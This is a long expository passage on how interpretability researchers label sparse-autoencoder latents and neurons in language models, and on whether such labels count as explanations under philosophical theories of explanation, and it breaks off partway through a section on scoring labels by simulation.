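# What Makes a Feature Label an Explanation: Labelling Neural Network Components, Testing the Labels and Saying What the Components Are For

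## Features, dictionaries and labels

Feature labelling is a practice in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers divide a network's internal activity into units called features and give each one a short description, such as "legal language" or "Arabic script". They use these labels to search a model for particular concepts, monitor it while it runs, or change its behaviour. Much of the literature calls such a label an "explanation" of the feature. Whether it is one depends on what someone wants explained, and a label that is right about one aspect of a feature may leave others unexplained.

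### Neurons and what they respond to

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Most of this work concerns language models, which first cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies such lists by tables of weights set during training and passes results through a non-linear function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, a final table of weights produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

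The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it produces on a given input. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers at each token, which together form an activation vector, a point in 512-dimensional space. Each neuron's activation is one coordinate of that point.

Neurons seem the obvious thing to label, partly for a technical reason. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the neuron axes special and training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with them. Other parts of a language model have no special axes. One example is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. One could apply an invertible transformation to its coordinates and reverse it in the weights that follow without changing the model's behaviour.

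Some neurons correspond to a recognisable property, such as the neurons in vision models that detect curves, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in the paper's own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic because they respond to several things that seem unrelated, at least to a person, though the cat and car example has since been disputed. An accurate label for the citations neuron would have to be a list, and even then nobody could tell from the neuron's activation alone whether the text was a citation or a line of Korean.

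### Directions and superposition

One response is to stop treating neurons as the units of analysis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If two features are present with strengths a₁ and a₂, and their directions are d₁ and d₂, the activation vector is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, and each further feature adds a term. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along an axis. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that directions are convenient because layers begin by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction.

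It is unsettled how much of a network this describes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features that networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features the hypothesis covers. The survey recommends stating the claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data.

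The choice of feature can greatly affect how accurately a classifier reads a model's activations. In a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers instead used such classifiers to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%.

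A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably has use for far more than 512 features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. This is plausible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and because most features are sparse (absent from most inputs), so two that overlap will seldom be present together. When one feature is present, those that overlap with it appear to be faintly present too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of it.

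Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger versions of the experiment, a network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. These results show that superposition can happen but, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, not how much of it happens in a large language model.

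If the hypothesis holds, we should expect polysemantic neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, follows *Toy Models* on this point, stating that the architecture sets the coordinate axes, training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on/off neuron and four features, A to D, which never occur together, are equally common and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the lowest achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no features are in superposition. So a polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence for superposition.

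### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that features really are overlapping directions. Someone still has to find them, without a list of what to look for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(Wx + b)

x′ = Dz + c

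Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers. W has one row for each of the m dictionary entries, and m is usually much larger than n. The function f is typically ReLU, so z is a list of m nonnegative numbers, most of them zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the columns, weighted by z. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The output x′ is the reconstruction of x.

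A latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation on each input. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's technical paper on a large public set of SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use this word to distinguish the learned directions from the conceptual features that supposedly make up the model's representations. A latent has a row of W, which reads it, and a column of D, which writes it back, and the two can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) explains why with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. One can still recover "cat" perfectly by reading along a different direction that is perpendicular to "happy".

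Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents. The number λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and scaling up D. Newer designs encourage sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest activations, while the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents.

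A case with two neurons and three latents can be worked by hand. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions as its illustration; three kinds of text will do here. Let the directions be

d₁ = (0.5, 0.87) for legal text,
d₂ = (0.5, −0.87) for recipes,
d₃ = (−1, 0) for computer code.

The three directions lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 on both legal text and recipes, so it is polysemantic. Let the three directions be both the rows of W and the columns of D, and set b and c to zero. A legal sentence produces x = (0.5, 0.87). Multiplying by W gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so z = (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns d₁, which equals x. The reconstruction error is zero, so the loss is just the penalty, λ.

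The penalty singles out this answer. Because the three directions sum to zero, the codes (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) also rebuild x perfectly, but their penalties are 4λ and 7λ.

A judgment in a lawsuit over a cookbook is harder to reconstruct because it contains both legal text and recipes, so x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 0). The encoder returns z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the decoder returns (0.5, 0). The right two latents are active, but interference halves their strength, and the squared error is 0.25. The dictionary has a low average error only if such documents are rare.

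The penalty causes a smaller distortion even in the easy case. With λ = 0.2, lowering the legal latent from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.01 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.02, so training will settle on an activation slightly too small. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this shrinkage among the reasons for the newer designs.

These calculations don't use the words "legal", "recipes" and "code", so swapping the words would change none of the numbers. The loss contains only the activation vector x, its reconstruction, the latent activations and a constant. It has no term for what a text means, what the network does with x afterwards, or what led training to produce the legal direction. If two networks were identical up to this layer, they would produce the same activations on the same text, and therefore the same dictionary, even if the later layers of one used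 the legal direction to predict courtroom vocabulary and those of the other multiplied it by zero. This is the basis for the charge that a dictionary only classifies activations.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their latents could in principle have reflected patterns in the training text that the network never used. Because training had ignored downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check. SAE training usually ignores such effects, but McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their SAEs a short extra round of training, with a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This term adds effects on the output to the objective, but not meaning or purpose.

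Real dictionaries are much larger than the toy one. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to about 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Whatever the reconstruction misses has no latent to label. Roughly 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

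### What a labelled latent looks like

The labels come after training. Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each latent its own page, called a dashboard. For Google's Gemma 3 models alone, it has dashboards for more than 64 million latents. The layout varies, but a full dashboard generally has top examples, a histogram of activations, a list of output words the latent promotes and a one-line label.

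The top examples are the passages on which the latent is most active, with shading on the tokens where it fires. For one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all the strongest examples mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and Templeton and colleagues named the latent after the bridge. It also fires more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

The histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength, including the weaker activations that the top examples leave out. Bricken and colleagues labelled one latent "Arabic script" and coloured its histogram by content. At activations above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script. Where the latent was barely active, the share was 25%, still far above the 0.13% in the training text as a whole.

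A latent's promoted words are the output tokens whose logits it would raise. Multiplying the latent's column of D by the weights that lead to the logits gives an estimate of this effect. The estimate is close to the real effect in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but in a deep network it leaves out the effect of the layers between the latent and the output.

A latent from the third layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is typical of the results. Its label on Neuronpedia is "legal terminology and references within court proceedings". The words it promotes include "CURIAM" (from *per curiam*, an opinion issued by a court as a whole), "Justices", "Lordships", "courtroom" and "jurors". It also promotes "AssemblyCulture" and "InjectAttribute", which look like programming terms and are not covered by the label. The latent fires on 1.271% of tokens. In a sample the size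 of the dashboard's (36,864 passages of 128 tokens), that would be about 60,000 tokens, and the top examples are a tiny fraction of them.

GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, generated that label automatically. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure, which is to collect passages on which the latent fires and ask a language model what they have in common. The details vary. For example, one Neuronpedia setting gives the model 24 tokens of text around each activation peak, along with the ten words the latent promotes most.

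A latent's label can depend on the labelling method and the labelling model. One latent in a larger Gemma 2 model has two labels on Neuronpedia, from two methods and two labelling models: "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". The first describes a setting and the second a word. The ten words the latent promotes, six forms of "dashboard" and four forms of "dash", don't show which is correct. Different latents can also have similar labels. In a single dictionary for the sixth layer of Gemma 2 2B, one latent is labelled "phrases related to legal terminology and concepts", another "references to legal cases and court rulings" and a third "terms and concepts related to legal matters and proceedings". The labels don't show whether these are separate units or one unit that the SAE has split.

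A label is a short description that a person or a language model attaches to a feature, based mostly on the inputs that activate it. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a help page for newcomers, calls each feature a "thing that the model knows", which claims much more than the procedure establishes.

### From neurons to latents

Researchers were labelling neurons before they used SAEs. Around 2020 they described neurons in vision models by hand, including curve detectors. In 2023, as Shu and colleagues recount, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller language model. Polysemantic neurons limited what such labels could achieve. Later that year Bricken's group and others applied SAEs to small language models, and in 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2 respectively. Researchers were now labelling latents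 instead of neurons, but they still chose labels in much the same way, by looking at what makes each one fire. Some researchers have since become less enthusiastic. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but also reports that the team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

### Three questions about a feature

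Someone who reads the label "legal terminology and references within court proceedings" on a dashboard may want to know what makes the latent fire. The answer is a condition that inputs must meet, and researchers can test it on passages the labeller never saw.

The reader may instead want to know how the latent's firing affects the rest of the network, which calls for changing its activation and watching the output. Bricken and colleagues say a good dictionary should provide both kinds of answer, and that the answers should be consistent. Lee and colleagues find that the literature often confuses the two, treating the fact that a researcher can read a feature from the activations as if it showed that the network uses the feature.

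Training may have produced a direction for legal text because the direction improved predictions about legal text, or as a by-product of something else. The passages and promoted words on the dashboard could look the same in either case, so they may not show why the network has the feature.

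## What a label would have to explain

The most serious objection to feature labels is that a labelled dictionary only sorts activations into named classes and doesn't explain them. On this view, saying that a latent fired "because it is the legal-language feature" explains nothing, because the latent was given that name for firing on legal language.

The standard example of an empty answer comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Doctors examining a medical student ask why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud him. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this answer. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects four complaints: that the answer is circular, that it is mysterious, that it gives the wrong causal information or none, and that a power to cause sleep is too specific to be a basic fact about nature.

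Explaining sleep by a dormitive virtue is circular if having the virtue just means reliably causing sleep. If the virtue is something more, the explanation is mysterious, because nobody has any evidence of the virtue apart from the sleep. The same dilemma applies to the label "legal terminology and references within court proceedings" on the latent in Gemma 2 2B. If the label only summarises the passages on which the latent fires, it cannot explain why the latent fires on them. If it means that the network has something further, such as a concept of law, the dashboard provides little evidence for that beyond the firing pattern and a list of promoted words.

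The causal complaint is that the student offers "dormitive virtue" as an explanation without knowing how opium causes sleep. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides that the body makes and bind to the same receptors in the brain. For a latent, part of the causal explanation is easy to obtain, since anyone can calculate from the encoder's formula whether it will fire. But the formula doesn't explain why legal text produces the activation vectors that make the latent fire.

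The student's answer has some value, since it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. Taylor notes that philosophers find a comparative version more acceptable: Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah did not. Similarly, "the model wrote 'jurors' because the legal latent was active" would, if true, pick out one latent from the thousands in the dictionary. Under Taylor's own test, an explanation must report that one thing depends on another, and the dependence must be of a kind that suits the context. A doctor usually wants a causal mechanism, while a metaphysician may want something else.

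### Four accounts, one label

Most theories of explanation allow that claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook entry, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining its development or behaviour. The theories differ on what such an entry lacks.

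For Carl Hempel, to explain an event was to show that it was to be expected. On the model he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, an explanation is a valid deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. Not every true generalisation is a law. The fact that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps explain why a particular gas expanded. If all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, that does not explain why one of them is. For the legal latent, the argument would be:

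All passages with terminology from court proceedings activate this latent.
This passage contains such terminology.
Therefore this passage activates the latent.

The first premise is unlikely to be true without exception, so a defender would need Hempel's statistical version, in which the premises must make the event highly probable. Dashboards mostly show what share of the text that activates a latent fits the label, but the defender needs the share of fitting text that activates the latent. These shares can differ greatly. The legal latent fires on 1.271% of tokens. Suppose that 80% of those tokens are in legal text, and that legal text makes up 5% of the corpus. The latent then fires on 0.01271 × 0.8 / 0.05, or about 20%, of legal tokens, so it would probably be inactive on any given legal token.

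It is also doubtful that the premise could be a law. It concerns one latent in one layer of one model, which makes it look more like the fact about the school board. But it also covers passages that nobody has written yet, and biologists rely on generalisations that have exceptions, such as Mendel's law of segregation, though philosophers disagree about whether to call these laws. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several more conventional candidates from deep learning, including the scaling laws that relate a model's error to its size and training data. But the theory it predicts would mainly describe coarse statistics of training, and a scaling law does not imply that a model will have a direction for court proceedings.

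A sound argument from a law can still fail to explain its conclusion. We can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, someone monitoring a model may infer from an active latent that the text is legal, but the latent does not explain why the text is legal. An argument can also fail because it cites something irrelevant. Men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, and this generalisation has no exceptions, but the pills are irrelevant. Suppose the legal latent responded to the word "court" wherever it appeared. Every court report containing the word would activate it, but the legal content would be as irrelevant as the pills. An article about a tennis court would also activate the latent, which would show that legal content does not explain the activation.

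That article is the sort of evidence that matters to James Woodward. For him, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if some factor had been different, and we find this out by intervening on that factor while holding other influences fixed. For example, one could replace the legal vocabulary in a passage about a courtroom with tennis vocabulary, keep the word "court", and see whether the activation falls. If it does, the legal content made a difference to the firing.

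This edit would not show what the latent's firing does to the rest of the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite an example from neuroscience of the difference between what activity indicates and what it does. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts carry information that predicts how the person will categorise the object.

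Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) held that a scientist explains a phenomenon by describing the mechanism behind it, which takes more than identifying a factor that makes a difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism in this tradition as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains the phenomenon. Here the phenomenon might be the model's use of courtroom vocabulary after a quotation from a judgment. An explanation would describe which earlier components respond to the quotation, how they produce activity along the latent's direction, which later components read that activity, and how they raise the logit of "jurors". The label describes only what one possible part of this mechanism responds to.

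Hu and colleagues recount how neuroscientists faced this gap. In the early 1970s, some researchers pointed to cells that respond selectively to faces to explain how the brain represents objects. Later lesion and stimulation experiments showed that these cells contribute to face perception, but not what the cells compute or how other brain regions use the result.

Philip Kitcher thought that science explains by unifying, that is, by using the same few patterns of argument again and again to derive many facts. Neuronpedia's dashboards seem to do the opposite, since they give each latent its own description. The descriptions could be said to share a pattern: the latent responds to text of kind K, this passage is of kind K, so the latent fires. But Kitcher also required a pattern to restrict what can fill its blanks, because otherwise "God wants it to be so, and what God wants is so" would unify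 everything. A pattern that accepts any description for K has the same defect. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a better example of unification in induction heads, which are components that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. Models reuse them for many tasks, so one account of how they work helps explain many behaviours.

### When a classification supports inference

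Classification is still useful because a good class lets people infer things they have not observed, but Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which classes are good. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to do so, whereas finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the next man to be one. Goodman called predicates that support inferences like the one about copper projectible. To show that past observations cannot by themselves identify these predicates, he invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue.

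Labellers have the same problem. If "legal text" fits every passage on a dashboard, so does "legal text if it is on this dashboard, and recipes otherwise". Nobody would propose the second label, but the passages do not rule it out. Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have long used to make predictions. This has limited use here, because people have long used "legal" to make predictions about documents but have almost never used it to predict a network's activations.

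Richard Boyd offered a reason why some classes support inferences. He described natural kinds as clusters of properties that occur together because of some mechanism. Members of a bird species resemble one another in plumage, song and anatomy because they interbreed and share ancestors, so a birdwatcher who sees the plumage can predict the song. A similar mechanism may exist for the legal latent. Legal words tend to follow legal words, so training a model to predict the next token could favour a direction that responds to legal text and also raises the logits of legal words. One could then infer what the latent promotes from what activates it. But the sparse autoencoder's own training might group the activations together. The class would then be partly a product of the tool, and inferences from it might fail with a different dictionary.

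Biology shows that a classification can be valuable before anyone can explain it. Early nineteenth-century naturalists considered Linnaeus's system artificial because it relied on a few characters, such as the sexual organs of plants. Jussieu, Adanson and other competitors used many. *The strange inversion of natural classification* (2010) argues that they did this without a theory of why organisms fall into groups, and that their classifications prompted Darwin's theory of common descent. Brady, in *Pattern Description, Process Explanation, and the History of the Morphological Sciences*, accepts that all observation involves concepts, but argues that these need not be the concepts of the eventual explanation. This is a reply to the objection that nobody can choose characters without some theory.

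Brady's main evidence comes from the work of the anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, who in 1818 proposed identifying a bone by its connections to other bones, whatever its size, shape or use. By this test, a human hand, a mole's paw and a bat's wing contain the same bones in the same order. His rival Georges Cuvier expected structure to follow function, so that animals with different ways of life would be built differently. Richard Owen later worked out the details of Geoffroy's approach. By 1858, a year before *On the Origin of Species*, Owen was using a fossil called *Archegosaurus* to bridge the gap between fish and reptiles, and he did not adopt Darwin's explanation afterwards. Thomas Huxley claimed that only Darwinism could have led anyone to look for such links, but Brady says the dates disprove this.

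Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour in 1869 and left gaps for undiscovered elements. For one of these he predicted an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler discovered that element, germanium, in 1886, and its values are 72.6 and 5.3. Scientists did not explain the table in terms of electrons until the twentieth century.

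These classes supported risky predictions about things that had played no part in defining them, which arbitrary sorting does not do. Sorting the elements by the number of letters in their names, for example, would teach us nothing about their densities. Geoffroy's rule implied that no animal would have its forearm above its upper arm. He also claimed that all vertebrates have the same bones, but Owen had to modify that claim when he could not make the skeletons match. The regularities that survived were striking enough to make people look for a cause.

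The legal latent passes a small test of this kind, because some of the words it promotes, such as "jurors", fit its label. They fit even though the dictionary was trained without regard to effects on the output. The agreement is weaker evidence if the labelling model saw those words before writing the label.

Wording can spoil such tests too. Brady warns that if scientists describe their observations in the language of an explanation, the observations can no longer count as evidence for it. Calling a latent "the network's concept of law" makes this mistake. Williams and colleagues recommend separating the vehicle (the internal state that does the representing) from the content (what it represents), because researchers use "feature" for both. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* suggests a stricter check for any system with named parts, which involves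 ignoring the names, since they play no role in how the system works, and trying to work out again what each part corresponds to. A node called "tree" in a hand-built probability model needs this check as much as a neuron does.

### Mechanistic explanation and its virtues

Interpretability researchers have begun to set standards of their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a mechanistic explanation of a neural network by four conditions. It must be:

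- model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the larger product around it, with its sampling methods and tools
- ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities in the model rather than convenient fictions
- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives a step-by-step chain from cause to phenomenon with no unexplained gaps
- falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions.

The legal label concerns the model and is falsifiable. Whether it is ontic depends on whether the latent corresponds to anything in the network outside the dictionary. It is not causal-mechanistic, because it gives no chain of steps. For the same reason, it cannot have what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, which is the degree to which the intermediate activations an explanation implies at each layer match the model's own. Two programs can reach the same answer by different steps, so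 matching the outputs is not enough to make an explanation faithful.

*Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper, draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science for virtues to use in choosing between explanations. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observations used to build it, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later observations. Precision measures how narrowly an explanation restricts what could be observed. The paper also lists prior probability, internal consistency, simplicity, falsifiability and an appeal to general laws.

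Accuracy has two components on a logarithmic scale. One, called descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation accounts for each observation separately. The other, co-explanation, measures what it gains by connecting them:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E) ) ]

Here E is the explanation and the x's are the observations. Suppose an account of the legal latent implies that it responds either to both of two Latin phrases or to neither, with equal probability. Each response then has a probability of ½, and both together also have a probability of ½, instead of the ¼ they would have if they were independent. If the latent does respond to both, the co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or one bit. Two unrelated labels, one for each phrase, would have a co-explanation of zero. Precision has two corresponding components, power and unification, which average over possible observations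 instead of using those already made.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves its score:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity. If adding "but not tennis reports" to the legal label costs 15 bits and improves the fit by 40, the original label was easy to vary. If the addition improves the fit by only 5 bits, it is not worth making.

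The result depends on how one measures simplicity. Researchers usually count a sparse autoencoder's active latents, so one active latent counts the same in a small dictionary as in a large one. If they measure in bits instead, picking out one entry takes 9 bits in a dictionary of 512 and 17 bits in one of 131,072. A larger dictionary then has to reconstruct the activations better or use fewer latents to make up for the extra bits.

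Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade methods, including plain clustering, which is roughly what dictionaries are accused of being. They judge that clustering fails the causal-mechanistic condition and sparse autoencoders partly meet it, and that both do badly on unification and general laws. One reason sparse autoencoders only partly meet the causal-mechanistic condition is that some latents have little effect on the model's output, which makes their activations almost free parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

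They are most positive about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed value or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A complete list of feature labels would describe a network's computation only if the strong feature hypothesis were true. This hypothesis says that all the features a network uses are directions, which is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. Perhaps few researchers would state the strong feature hypothesis explicitly, but a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one relies on it.

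There are good reasons to doubt it. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, which has a definite role but need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a latent like this, the inputs that activate it most might look random, and only someone who understood the procedure could label it. Some knowledge may also have no variable of its own. A chess program can choose one move over another because it has searched thousands of continuations, without storing a reason for the choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called knowledge tacit if it lies in how a system works rather than in something the system stores.

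A larger dictionary can make the description worse. A network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions of length 1, all at right angles. A six-entry dictionary rebuilds "red circle" from two latents, each with an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A nine-entry dictionary can have an entry for each combination. It rebuilds "red circle" from one latent with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty steers training towards the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though the network represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every input.

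These examples show that a model can work this way, but not how much of a real language model does. Many directions do seem to match simple concepts, and a catalogue can be good enough for finding an example of something worrying. It can show that nothing worrying remains only if the strong hypothesis is true. Even a correct entry can leave the model's method unexplained. For example, "It recognises Arabic with its Arabic latent" leaves open whether the model only checks for letters of the alphabet or is also sensitive to grammar.

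### Choosing a decomposition, a question and a contrast

The six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries raise the question of which decomposition is right. Williams and colleagues argue that experiments alone cannot settle this, because researchers start with assumptions about what a good explanation is and at what level to look for it. They reject the idea that a network has a single true decomposition, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Someone who only wants to detect red circles may prefer the nine entries, but someone who wants to predict how the model will represent a combination missing from its training data should prefer the six, because those entries can combine in new ways.

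Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to disagree, since they argue that every network contains a single underlying account of how it computes its outputs, for researchers to recover. But they also say that the best explanation depends on the asker's concepts and what the asker wants to do with it. These positions are compatible if people with different purposes ask different questions about a network, and how the network works determines the answer to each. Explanations can still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, which cannot both be true even if the groups had different purposes.

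Hu and colleagues advise researchers to specify precisely what they want to explain. For labels, this means stating a contrast as well as a question. The answer to "Why did the legal latent fire on this sentence from a judgment?" depends on what the sentence is compared with. If it is compared with a report on a tennis match, "legal terminology" may be enough. With a sentence from a statute, which is also legal, only the part of the label about court proceedings could help. With the next sentence of the same judgment, where the latent did not fire, the label explains nothing, because it fits both sentences.

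A label explains something only relative to a stated question and contrast, and the evidence it needs depends on the question. Suppose someone asks why the model wrote "jurors" rather than "spectators". Even a label that fits all the passages that activate the latent doesn't explain this choice. To cite the latent as the reason, one would have to show that "jurors" would not have been more likely than "spectators" if the latent had been inactive.

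## Writing a label from activations and testing its predictions

If the label "legal terminology" correctly describes what makes a latent fire, the latent should be active on unseen passages that contain legal terminology and inactive on other text.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 and established the usual way to test such predictions. In a step called simulation, GPT-4 uses only a label and a passage to predict how active the neuron is on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

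Labelling became expensive once researchers had dictionaries with millions of latents. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to label 1.5 million latents of GPT-2. Its own open-source pipeline could label them for $1,300 using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

### From activations to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of EleutherAI's pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a model and its sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires. For each latent they choose 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the activating tokens with brackets and note each activation's strength. Llama 3.1 70B then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. This costs about $200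 per million latents. A latent that responds to a pattern spread over hundreds of tokens will probably get a poor label, because the passages are too short to show the pattern.

A label depends heavily on which passages the labeller sees. A labeller who saw only the strongest examples for the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet would name the bridge and miss the weaker activations on other bridges and monuments. Seeing examples of every strength might instead lead the labeller to write "tourist attractions", which is too vague to predict the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found both problems when they compared labels for more than 500 latents. Labels written from top examples alone excluded inactive passages better, but they missed more of the passages on which the latent fired weakly, and their average scores were lower. Researchers who also test on top examples alone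 will not notice the missed passages.

Other choices made less difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about as well as Llama's, and both were similar to a person's. Asking the labelling model to reason step by step did not significantly improve its labels, and in EleutherAI's earlier tests it made them vaguer. Labels for latents, however, scored much higher than labels for neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token.

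### Four scores and the errors they miss

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. To compare the common scores on these labels, suppose that the latent fires equally often after each contraction, that only one "stop" in ten follows either of them, and that the scoring model applies every label without mistakes.

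**Simulation** asks a language model to predict the activation on every token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ]

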